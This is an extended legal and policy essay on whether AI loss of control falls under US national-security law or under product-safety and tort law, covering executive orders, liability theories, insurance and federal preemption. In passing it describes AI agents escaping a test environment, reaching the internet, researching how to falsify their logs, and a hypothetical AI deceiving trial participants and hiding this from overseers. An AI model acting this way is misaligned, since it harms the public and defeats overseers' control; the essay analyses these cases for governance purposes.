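The federal government has listed loss of control among dangers to security at least once. In Executive Order 14110 (2023), President Biden defined a class of powerful models by the serious risks they could pose to "security, national economic security, national public health or safety". His examples were help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and the evasion of human control through deception. Developers had to report on such models under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. But the definition covered both security and public safety, so Biden did not have to choose between them. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

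Since then, federal officials have concentrated on what people might do with AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists cyberattacks, new security vulnerabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as possible national-security risks from frontier models. Elsewhere, the plan calls for research on control because the White House was concerned that nobody can fully predict how advanced models will behave, which makes them hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake.

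CAISI's testing has a similar focus. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes voluntary agreements under which the center evaluates models before release for national-security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That list does not include loss of control, though the description does not rule it out.

Trump narrowed the focus further in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He ordered agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before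 they release it to other trusted partners. Trump specified that this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

The order does not mention loss of control. It would cover a model only if the model had strong hacking skills, whether or not it obeyed its operators. The order's section on crime directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, which presupposes a person behind the break-in. Still, the models most able to break out of a test environment are likely to be the ones with strong hacking skills, so NSA staff might examine the right models for loss of control even though they would be measuring hacking skill.

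Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum to the national security agencies that comes closer to addressing loss of control. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires them to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This requirement applies to the government's own tools and places no duty on a developer whose model escapes from a private laboratory. The Service also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. This went much further than a voluntary review, but the stated concern was again what the model could do, not whether anyone could control it.

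Some outside experts classify loss of control as a security matter more readily than officials do. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a Center for a New American Security report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, lists it with automated cyberattacks and biosecurity risks as a matter for policymakers and national security experts. The report calls for CAISI to lead federal work on AI risks and for a working group led partly by the National Security Council. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, called frontier AI a national security challenge in its response to the June order, while noting that the order concentrates on cybersecurity.

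The administration handles some AI risk outside the security agencies. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord relies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), which are ordinary methods of corporate compliance.

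In October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The director oversees intelligence agencies and the chairman oversees consumer protection, so the president is treating AI as a matter of both national security and product safety. The force has two other leaders and no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

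### The NSA's request about cryptography

The most forceful reported use of the security label came in December 2026 and did not involve loss of control. On December 2, the NSA and two other federal cyber offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately urged operators of the government's classified and military networks to speed up their move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

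The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, some weeks earlier, to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the report, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

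The companies replied on December 5 in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that neither mentioned the reported request nor announced a pause. They said they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the government. They had since restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they would not publish their methods. They also defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

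A day later, VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the administration had asked for a pause and that it was unclear whether every company had agreed. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. He also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several of them. He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, officials are secretly exercising power that the June order did not publicly give them, which is close to what the securitization theorists described. The account rests on one reporter's unnamed sources, and he does not explain what legal authority, if any, the administration used.

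Cryptography meets the five criteria much more easily than loss of control does. Foreign governments would exploit a broken code, the best experts on the damage work with classified information, and the encryption protects military networks and communications worldwide. As far as anyone has reported, the developers had full control of their models throughout. The request therefore shows how federal officials act when they regard an AI capability as a security matter, but it is weak evidence that they would respond the same way to an escaped model.

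The NSA reportedly asked for a pause but did not order one, and the difference matters legally. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider a law that would let the government classify AI research, as it already does with nuclear research. They expect courts to treat a ban on publishing such research as a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it happens. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, so the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher think that defending such a law might depend on convincing a court that misaligned AI meets this standard. The government would have had difficulty meeting it for the cryptography findings, because its own agencies had just announced that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

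## What makes a danger a matter of product safety and tort law

If loss of control is a product-safety matter, victims do not have to wait for a legislature to act. Tort law, which makes people pay for harm they wrongly cause, already applies to AI companies as it does to other businesses. State judges made most of it, case by case, and federal judges apply it when they hear disputes under state law. State attorneys general also enforce their states' consumer-protection statutes.

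Whether any of this covers an escaped model depends on what the victim has to prove. Five legal theories matter most:

- Negligence: the defendant owed the victim a duty of reasonable care, fell short of it, and so caused an injury.
- Strict product liability: a company in the business of selling a product sold it with a defect, and the defect caused an injury. The victim does not have to prove carelessness as such. With software, the defect is usually in the design, because every copy is the same, or in a missing warning.
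- Abnormally dangerous activity: the defendant did something uncommon that carries a high risk of physical harm even when everyone takes care, and that harm followed. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger in *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for Noema magazine. Having been careful is no defense.
- Public nuisance: the defendant unreasonably interfered with a right that the whole public shares, such as clean water or a passable road. A state can ask a court to make the defendant end the interference. A private person can usually sue only over a special injury that the rest of the public did not suffer.
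- Unfair or deceptive practices: a business misled consumers or treated them unfairly. The wording varies from state to state.

### Is AI software a product?

Product liability law developed around physical objects. The American Law Institute's Restatement, a summary of the law that many judges follow, defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". It also counts things like electricity as products if sellers distribute them in much the same way. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, so a game publisher is not strictly liable when a player imitates the violence in a game.

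The leading AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following long conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. The company argued that the app was a service, which would have defeated the product claims. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. She ruled that the app is a product for claims about its design rather than what the chatbots had said. The design choices at issue included not confirming users' ages, not letting them exclude indecent content, and having characters imitate human mannerisms. One of her precedents was a Florida decision that treated Lyft's app as a product in a suit over a driver whom the app had allegedly distracted. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbots' output as speech that the First Amendment protects.

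The *Garcia* ruling came from one trial judge at the start of the case, when judges must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The judge later refused to let the defendants appeal early, as the National Law Review notes. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so an appeals court is unlikely to review her reasoning.

Later decisions differ. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, presents *Garcia* as part of a trend in which judges look at what software does and how it is designed. But in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California court refused to extend product liability to the features of social media platforms, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The plaintiffs still won in March 2026, when the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that addict young users.

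California judges will soon have to consider whether chatbots are products. In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped a dozen suits against OpenAI under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a step that National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) compares to the beginnings of large-scale product litigation. The title does not settle that question, and a federal ruling from April also left it open. The ruling let a family sue OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. OpenAI had argued that the case should end or wait because of a related suit in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Congress could settle the question nationwide by passing the AI LEAD Act, which a later section covers.

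The distinction between words and design matters less for an escaped agent. The judge in *Garcia* needed it because the harm came from conversations. If an agent breaks into a water plant and changes the chemical dose, the harm comes from what the agent did to a machine, and the developer could hardly argue that the agent was only expressing ideas. The difficulty in applying product liability to an escaped agent is that a company must have sold something.

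### Users and strangers

Most of the suits so far concern people who used a chatbot, or their families. In a typical case, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court on June 1, 2026. The state's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicides, aided mass shooters and addicted children, while OpenAI advertised it as safe and reliable.

Four of the counts rely on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. To show that a practice is unfair, the state must prove that it causes substantial injury, that its benefits do not outweigh the injury, and that consumers could not reasonably have avoided it. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. Each willful violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000, and a violation counts as willful if the company should have known its conduct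 was unfair or deceptive. The attorney general also alleges negligence and gross negligence, and asks the court to end what he calls a public nuisance. He expressly disclaims any federal claim. Even the count that relies on a federal children's privacy law uses it only to show a violation of Florida's act.

The attorneys general of eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints share large identical passages and that many of the claims resemble those the states had just settled with Meta. California has its own suit against OpenAI, covered in a later section.

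Most of the grounds for Florida's case are missing when a model escapes. The victims may never have opened an account, seen an advertisement or accepted any terms. Florida's act applies only to "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing goods or services, and a private laboratory test is hard to describe as any of these. A state could argue instead that the developer broke a promise to its customers to keep its models under control. That might be a good claim, but it would concern the customers the company misled, not the strangers its model hurt.

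California's Unfair Competition Law is broader. It forbids any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, so a plaintiff can base a claim on a breach of another law, such as a ban on breaking into computers. Four nonprofits used it on November 12, 2026, to ask a San Francisco court to restrain five AI developers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the July escape. Private plaintiffs must show they lost money or property. They can win a court order, which might stop a dangerous test, or get their money back, but they cannot win damages for costs such as hospital bills.

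### A model that escapes before anyone buys it

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model. The model escapes the test environment, breaks into the control system of a town's water plant, and raises the dose of a treatment chemical. Forty residents fall ill, the chemical ruins the plant's pumps, and the town's restaurants close for a week.

Product liability fits this case badly. The developer has not sold or distributed anything. It's also unclear what would count as a defect, since judges usually ask whether a product was more dangerous than its buyers expected or whether a safer design was available, and a model in testing has no buyers and no final design. The only people the company should have warned are perhaps all those who operate computers on the internet. Being a stranger to the developer would not itself prevent a victim from suing, because Florida and many other states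 let bystanders sue over a defective product.

A plaintiff could point out that such tests sometimes include a model already on sale, as they did in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI would answer that it had switched off safeguards for the test and never sold that version. If the model had escaped from a paying customer instead, product liability would fit much better, and the plaintiff might also have a claim against companies further up the supply chain. In *Garcia*, the judge let the mother proceed against Google as a component maker because she alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and had substantially helped integrate its models into it.

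Negligence fits the water plant better because it applies to conduct, whether or not the defendant sells anything. Under the Florida rule that the judge used in *Garcia*, a duty arises whenever a human endeavor creates a general and foreseeable risk of harming others, provided the defendant is in a position to control the risk. The relevant time for judging control is before the model escapes, when the developer chooses the test, the safeguards and the containment, even if the developer could not control the model afterward.

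The residents then have to show what the developer should have done differently. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of an article by Weil, predicts that this will be extremely difficult, partly because judges do not count "don't build it" as a reasonable precaution. The July incident suggests it may sometimes be easy. OpenAI's staff had an alert on June 27 and let the test continue, and on July 7 the company restarted its cybersecurity tests, after which agents got back onto the internet. A jury would not need to understand how a neural network works to judge either decision. It would be harder to show fault in a developer that did everything its competitors do and still lost control.

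Breaking a safety statute can also count as negligence, if the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of harm. The *Garcia* judge allowed such a claim under a Florida law on child exploitation. Residents could make the same argument against a developer that ignored the safety framework required by California's SB 53. A court might reject it, because the act leaves it to the attorney general to seek penalties.

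If the court applied strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the residents would not have to argue over precautions. Testing frontier models meets the requirement that the activity be uncommon, since only a few companies do it. The residents would have more difficulty showing that the risk stays high even when everyone is careful. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railroad car near Chicago, and a federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper strictly liable. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that careful handling could have prevented the leak, so negligence was an adequate remedy. An AI developer's lawyer would make the same argument. If the residents cite the monitoring that OpenAI installed after July to show that such an attack is avoidable, they strengthen their negligence claim but weaken their strict liability claim.

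Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that nobody knows how to make highly capable AI systems reliably safe, so some of the danger remains whatever the developer does. I think he is right about future systems, but I also think a court would hesitate to accept the argument because it has to rule on the accident in front of it, so a plaintiff would be wise to plead both theories.

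Public nuisance law fits an AI escape better than it fits a chatbot. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company did not control its drugs after selling them. A developer running a dangerous test on its own computers looks more like a factory polluting a river. The town's water is also the sort of public right nuisance law has long covered. The theory would be most useful to a state trying to stop the tests and least useful to a resident seeking compensation.

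### Foreseeability, causation and financial loss

A defendant is not negligent for failing to prevent something that no reasonable person could have expected. In 2023 a developer might have made that argument about an escape. Since July 2026 it would be a hard argument to make, and the companies' own documents make it harder. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned investors in October that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". In most states, it is enough that harm of that general kind was foreseeable, even if the developer did not foresee the harm at the water plant in particular.

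Causation has two parts. The residents first have to show that they would not have fallen ill but for the developer's conduct. Software agents leave records, which both companies used in July to reconstruct much of the attack. But reading the records takes weeks, and the outside investigators found that some agents had researched how to falsify them. If models from two developers had been operating in the plant's network, the residents might struggle to prove which model changed the dose.

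The plaintiffs also have to show proximate cause, meaning that the harm followed closely enough from the carelessness for it to be fair to hold the defendant liable. Another person's intervening crime sometimes relieves the first wrongdoer of liability. That rule probably does not protect a developer whose agent picked the target and planned the break-in by itself, because an AI agent is not a legal person and no one can sue or imprison it. Even when a human commits the crime, the defendant remains liable if that crime was the very thing the defendant should have guarded against. The developer would have a better defense in blaming the town if the plant's operators had ignored a security update for months. In most states, a jury could then divide the damages between the developer and the town.

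The residents and the owner of the pumps could sue over the escaped model, but the restaurants probably could not. Negligence law generally gives no compensation for purely economic loss, which is financial loss without injury to the plaintiff's body or property. After a gas leak at Aliso Canyon near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, local businesses sued for the income they lost. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019, largely because it saw no principled way to limit liability once it allowed recovery for such losses.

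That rule matters for AI agents because most of what they have damaged so far is data. Unless a court treats data as property, or finds a contract or special relationship between the two companies, the victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face could have a weak negligence claim even if the other company was obviously careless.

### More harm than a company can pay for

Tort law discourages carelessness because people expect to pay for the harm they cause, but a company can pay only until it runs out of money.

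A firm worth $50 billion might run a 0.1% risk each year of causing a $2 trillion loss. The expected harm is $2 billion a year. But the victims could collect no more than the firm is worth, because shareholders do not owe a company's debts. The firm's expected liability is therefore 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million a year, one-fortieth of the expected harm. If the firm could remove the risk for $300 million a year, doing so would save society $1.7 billion a year on average, but the firm would lose $250 million. Its expected liability would stay at $50 million even if the loss grew to $20 trillion because, as Weil put it in Noema, once a loss would bankrupt the company, making it larger does not affect the company's finances.

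The calculation leaves out other reasons for caution. Executives have consciences and reputations, and in the worst cases they would die too. Its result also depends on the firm's size. Florida's complaint put OpenAI's valuation at more than $850 billion. At that figure, the expected liability would be $850 million a year, over 40% of the harm. However, a valuation is mostly a guess about future profits, and most of those profits would disappear after a catastrophe the company had caused, so the victims would probably collect far less.

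Weil proposes to charge for the missing part earlier, by having courts award punitive damages on top of compensation after a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would divide that $2 billion among the participants, giving each another $20 million.

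For the $50 billion firm, liability has to make up $1.95 billion a year, the difference between $2 billion and $50 million. If p is the yearly chance of the catastrophe, L the loss, W the firm's worth and q the yearly chance of a smaller accident, each smaller accident has to cost the firm p × (L − W) ÷ q in punitive damages:

| Yearly chance of a smaller accident | Punitive damages needed each time |
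|---|---|
| 20% | $9.75 billion |
| 3.9% | $50 billion, everything the firm has |
| 2% | $97.5 billion |

If the yearly chance of a warning shot is below 3.9%, the method cannot close the gap, because an award large enough to do so would bankrupt the firm. At 2%, the victims could collect at most $50 billion, which adds $1 billion a year to the firm's expected costs and closes about half the gap. Weil acknowledges that his scheme works poorly if developers expect warning shots to be rare.

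Current law would not permit these awards. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil would have to extend them to ordinary carelessness and even to strict liability. He thinks state courts could do this, but that legislatures are more likely to. The federal Constitution is a harder obstacle, because state legislatures cannot change it. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that awards of ten or more times the compensation will seldom satisfy due process. If the smaller accident did $10 million of harm, a punitive award of $9.75 billion would be 975 times the compensation. Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples. The best may be *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage than it did. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams*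 (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and that would include nearly everyone hurt in Weil's catastrophe.

The jury would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. Weil replies that a regulator has to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and before anyone has seen the system fail. This seems right to me, though an agency can revise a bad estimate more easily than a court can.

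Reports from 2026 give Weil some reason to think the smaller accidents happen often. The nonprofits' complaint cites news reports that AI companies were investigating first dozens and eventually thousands of cases in which their models acted without human control. If even a small share of those reports is accurate, warning shots are common. But few of them seem to have caused the kind of harm that leads to a lawsuit. According to the complaint, one agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and another got around a paywall on Georgia's vote counts. Punitive damages require a plaintiff with a compensable injury, and someone who lost nothing has no reason to sue.

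A developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely, for instance by training its models to avoid misbehavior that people notice. Weil acknowledges that the measures that prevent small accidents may differ from those that prevent the large one, although he sees no strong reason to expect that they will.

### What insurers will cover

Weil's other remedy is a law requiring developers to carry liability insurance, with the required coverage increasing with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer could not deploy a model if no insurer would sell it a policy it could afford and its investors would not put up the money instead. The requirement would take effect before any accident, and an insurer might judge the risk more soberly than the people building the model.

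This approach works only if someone sells the insurance. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" in its S-1 of October 26, 2026, the document a company files before it first offers shares to the public. According to the filing, a single insurer or even the whole industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports. The company also told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

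Lawyers write these warnings broadly because investors can sue over a risk the company left out, so the filing is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about insurance, because the company has direct experience with it. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) cites a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover. The settlement was less than a thousandth of the loss in the example.

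Insurers may become more willing to cover AI risks. Trout, who works for a start-up in the field, describes established insurers beginning to exclude these risks and new firms competing to cover them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that insurance against cyberattacks took about twenty years to mature. Until AI insurance matures too, a strict insurance mandate would work much like a ban on the most capable models, and insurers would decide when to lift it.

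*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a compromise modeled on nuclear power. Only developers would be liable for critical AI accidents. Their liability would be strict, but capped at an amount insurers could cover. A company's solvency already limits what it can pay, so the cap may not make developers more reckless. Weil rejects the comparison with the Price-Anderson Act, the nuclear liability law that a later section covers. He argues that engineers know how to run a reactor safely, so regulators can enforce safe practice while the public carries the remaining risk. Frontier AI has no such practice to enforce, so he wants developers to carry that risk themselves.

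### Federal security or federal safety?

Some critics conclude from these limits that tort law cannot be the main protection against AI catastrophes. In Lawfare's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would use it mostly to fill gaps until regulators take over. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds tort law reasonably well suited to everyday AI harms and weakest at governing how companies develop frontier models. That criticism mainly targets proposals to hold developers responsible for what their customers do. An escape from a laboratory involves no customer, but the arithmetic still applies to it.

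This calculation does not make loss of control a matter of national security, because it uses only a probability, a loss and the worth of a firm, and would be the same for a dam or a chemical plant. The economist Steven Shavell made the general argument in 1984 that when an accident could cost more than the responsible party owns, lawmakers should set safety rules in advance rather than rely on liability alone. Inspectors and auditors can enforce such rules, and nothing in the argument requires the military, intelligence agencies or secrecy.

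States can also regulate before the harm occurs, so the calculation doesn't show that the rules have to be federal. Illinois, for example, already requires independent audits of frontier developers. The better argument for federal rules is that most of the loss could fall outside the state that sets the rules. Only about one American in nine lives in California, so if a $2 trillion loss fell evenly across the country, nearly nine-tenths of it would fall on people who cannot vote there. California's legislature might therefore give too much weight to the jobs and tax revenue at home. The state also could not pay for the damage, since $2 trillion is about six times its annual budget. Both points favor a federal safety agency and perhaps a federal compensation fund. CSIS's first recommendation, a federal database of AI incidents modeled on the system through which pilots report near misses,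 fits this approach.

Weil sees a role for the government's security expertise in one situation, the theft of frontier models by a foreign government's hackers. He suggests that the government help protect the models directly, because even a developer that is fully liable for what happens after a theft may be unable to keep those hackers out. A developer trying to stop its own model from escaping is in a different position, because it controls the computers, the test and the decision to run it, and the threat of a lawsuit can still influence all three.

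## The arguments for exclusive federal authority and for state authority

In disputes over state AI laws, people who want Washington to have sole authority usually appeal to national security, and their opponents appeal to the states' duty to protect residents. Both tend to skip steps. Applied to loss of control, the federal argument needs four premises:

1. Loss of control threatens the whole nation.
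2. A danger to the whole nation is a matter of defense and foreign affairs.
3. Defense and foreign affairs belong exclusively to the federal government.
4. State rules on building AI models regulate those matters.

If all four are true, states may not make such rules, even while Congress does nothing.

The argument for exclusive federal authority comes mostly from three texts. In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (2024), Ball, then a policy researcher, and Rozenshtein, a law professor, opposed SB 1047, a California bill much stricter than the later SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to give "reasonable assurance", under oath, that the models could not cause mass casualties with certain weapons or $500 million of damage to the state's critical infrastructure. As a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, Frazier made the constitutional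 case to a House subcommittee in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025). The White House's *National Policy Framework* (March 2026), a short set of recommendations to Congress, calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications".

None of the three discusses a model that escapes from its developer. Frazier's main example is bioweapons, so his argument covers loss of control only by extension.

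### A danger to the whole nation

OpenAI's head of global affairs comes close to claiming that loss of control threatens the whole nation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) warned that failures of the most capable systems could have consequences far beyond the country that developed them.

Few losses of control would be that large, and the July attack mostly hurt one company. The state laws in dispute cover catastrophes, and a supporter of federal control could argue that their sponsors must therefore think the danger is grave. But many local disasters would exceed California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. A nightclub fire in West Warwick, Rhode Island, killed 100 people in 2003, and the state responded by rewriting its own fire code. The premise is true of the worst losses of control, but the state laws also apply to much smaller ones.

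According to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, a leaked draft of the Trump administration's December 2025 order called the suspicion behind SB 53 "purely speculative". If the danger is speculative, it is hard to argue that it is so serious that only the federal government may deal with it. The March framework does not describe the danger, so it avoids this problem.

### From national danger to national defense

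Frazier argues that the framers gave the federal government sole responsibility for matters affecting the country's economic and political stability. He names contagions, wars and economic collapse as the kind of crisis they had in mind, and concludes that emerging threats from AI put frontier models "squarely and exclusively" under national authority.

His list shows that the argument from scale covers too much. States have fought contagion since before there was a federal government. In 1824 Chief Justice John Marshall listed quarantine laws among the powers the states had never surrendered. States also charter banks and supervise insurance companies, even though a wave of failures could damage the whole economy. If the possible size of a disaster were enough to make it a defense matter, the states would lose much of their public-health and building law.

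Frazier's bioweapons example can't replace his appeal to scale, because it depends on there being an enemy. He cites researchers at Georgia Tech and Yale who warned that synthetic pathogens might soon go undetected, and he worries about "bad actors" who would make them. Such people are a good reason to involve the armed forces and intelligence agencies, but that reason doesn't apply to an escaped model that no one directs.

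Ball and Rozenshtein also link AI to defense through classified intelligence, asking how state legislators without access to it can weigh safety rules against the harm those rules might do to a "geopolitically crucial industry". To judge how dangerous a model is, a legislator mainly needs technical evidence from its developer, and OpenAI and Hugging Face apparently reconstructed the July attack without any classified information. But a legislator deciding how much a six-month delay would harm the country might want to know how far behind China is, and some of that information is probably classified. So the argument has some force against a state law that would delay models, but much less against one that requires a company to report an accident.

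### Federal and exclusively federal

The weakest step in the argument for exclusive federal authority is the inference that federal authority must be exclusive. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, a critique of the March framework, accepts that AI development crosses state lines and has security implications. It argues that these facts explain why Congress can or should regulate, but don't show why states cannot.

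Frazier answers that states can't treat federal inaction on a national problem as an invitation to act. Otherwise all fifty would test the limits of their power and create the kind of discord the Constitution was meant to end. He relies on Alexander Hamilton's complaints in *The Federalist* about states obstructing one another's trade. But Hamilton also explained, in *Federalist* No. 32, when a federal power excludes the states. It does so if the Constitution expressly makes the power exclusive, if it gives the power to the federal government and forbids it to the states, or if state use of the power would be "absolutely and totally contradictory and repugnant". The second rule would bar a state from raising its own navy, but none of the three clearly bars a state from making a company publish its safety plans.

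Frazier is right that states are not always free to legislate when Congress is silent. Even without a federal statute, courts sometimes strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce or intrude on foreign relations, as the next section explains. But judges in those cases usually look at what the particular law does rather than whether its subject is important to the nation.

Ball and Rozenshtein argue only that Congress should pass a preemption statute, so their argument doesn't require federal authority to be exclusive. Such a statute would be largely unnecessary if the Constitution already barred these state laws. The White House also addressed its framework to Congress. If Frazier is right, a judge could already strike down the main parts of SB 53, whereas on Ball and Rozenshtein's view, the law is bad policy but remains valid until Congress preempts it.

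In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended enforcing existing laws and spending $32 billion on AI research, but it did not recommend licensing models or requiring that they be tested. Ball and Rozenshtein thought Congress might have deliberately chosen not to regulate, rather than being gridlocked. Even so, a working group's recommendations do not displace state law, and the Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws is some evidence that most senators did not want to stop the states.

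### Rules for building models

Frazier argues that one state's AI requirements would shape the model that everyone gets. A model trained to satisfy one state will differ from a model trained to satisfy another, but training takes months and costs a great deal, so no company could do it fifty times. Frazier contrasts this with pork, since a pig is the same wherever it is raised. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very tight pens.

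This would be a serious objection to a state law that dictated how to train a model. But the acts in California, New York and Illinois mostly require disclosure, and a developer can send the same framework to all three states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do had become law.

Frazier could reply that the modest laws are only the beginning. Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal think tank, opposes broad preemption but agrees on this point. In *Congress Should Do Something*, he expects states to pass stronger laws by 2029 as the risks become harder to deny. So the claim that states are regulating how companies build models is only slightly true now but could become much truer.

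Frazier and the White House would both divide authority by separating the development of AI from its use. Frazier calls development a national undertaking and would let states regulate uses within their borders. States would still have a lot to regulate, such as discrimination in hiring or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but they could do very little about loss of control. The July agents escaped during training and testing, so under this division a state could regulate how a school uses ChatGPT, but not the test from which the agents escaped.

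The line between development and deployment is also hard to draw. Just Security asks which of the two a law regulates if it makes developers report their safety tests but doesn't require any tests. It also points to agents that adjust their own parameters while they work. If an agent escaped control after adjusting its parameters, lawyers could argue that the cause lay in either phase.

### Arguments that do not depend on security

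Advocates of preemption usually combine the security argument with several others, most of which would still apply if everyone agreed that loss of control was a product-safety problem.

| Argument | Does it depend on security? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| State legislators lack classified information | Mostly | Federal judgments about weapons and foreign rivals |
| States lack experts and money | No | A capable federal agency |
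| Fifty sets of rules would burden developers | No | Uniform rules, whether from Congress or from states that copy one another |
| Strict rules would help China catch up | Partly | Lighter rules, whoever writes them |
| One state would decide for the whole country | No | A decision by Congress |

The argument about expertise is strong. Ball and Rozenshtein doubted that California, with a budget deficit and state pay scales, could hire people able to supervise frontier developers. Bullock, who is more sympathetic to state laws, makes a similar point about Illinois, where SB 315 requires auditors with "demonstrated competence" but gives no agency explicit power to write rules defining it. Because companies choose and pay their own auditors, he expects auditors to compete to cause the least trouble. He also notes that Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a framework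 that describes its safety practices only in cursory terms.

The expertise argument works only if the federal government builds the expertise. The White House framework asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and also asks it not to create any new federal rulemaking body for AI. If Congress followed both recommendations, states would have to stop writing rules on loss of control, and the federal government would not write them either, despite its greater capacity. The framework does ask for security agencies to have enough technical skill to understand frontier models, but they could have that skill without regulating the models.

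In arguing for uniformity, Ball and Rozenshtein point out that Americans don't have different electrical outlets in different states. But outlets match across the country mainly because state and local governments chose to adopt the same standard into law, the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes. Frontier AI laws could become uniform in the same way, and the three state acts are already very similar.

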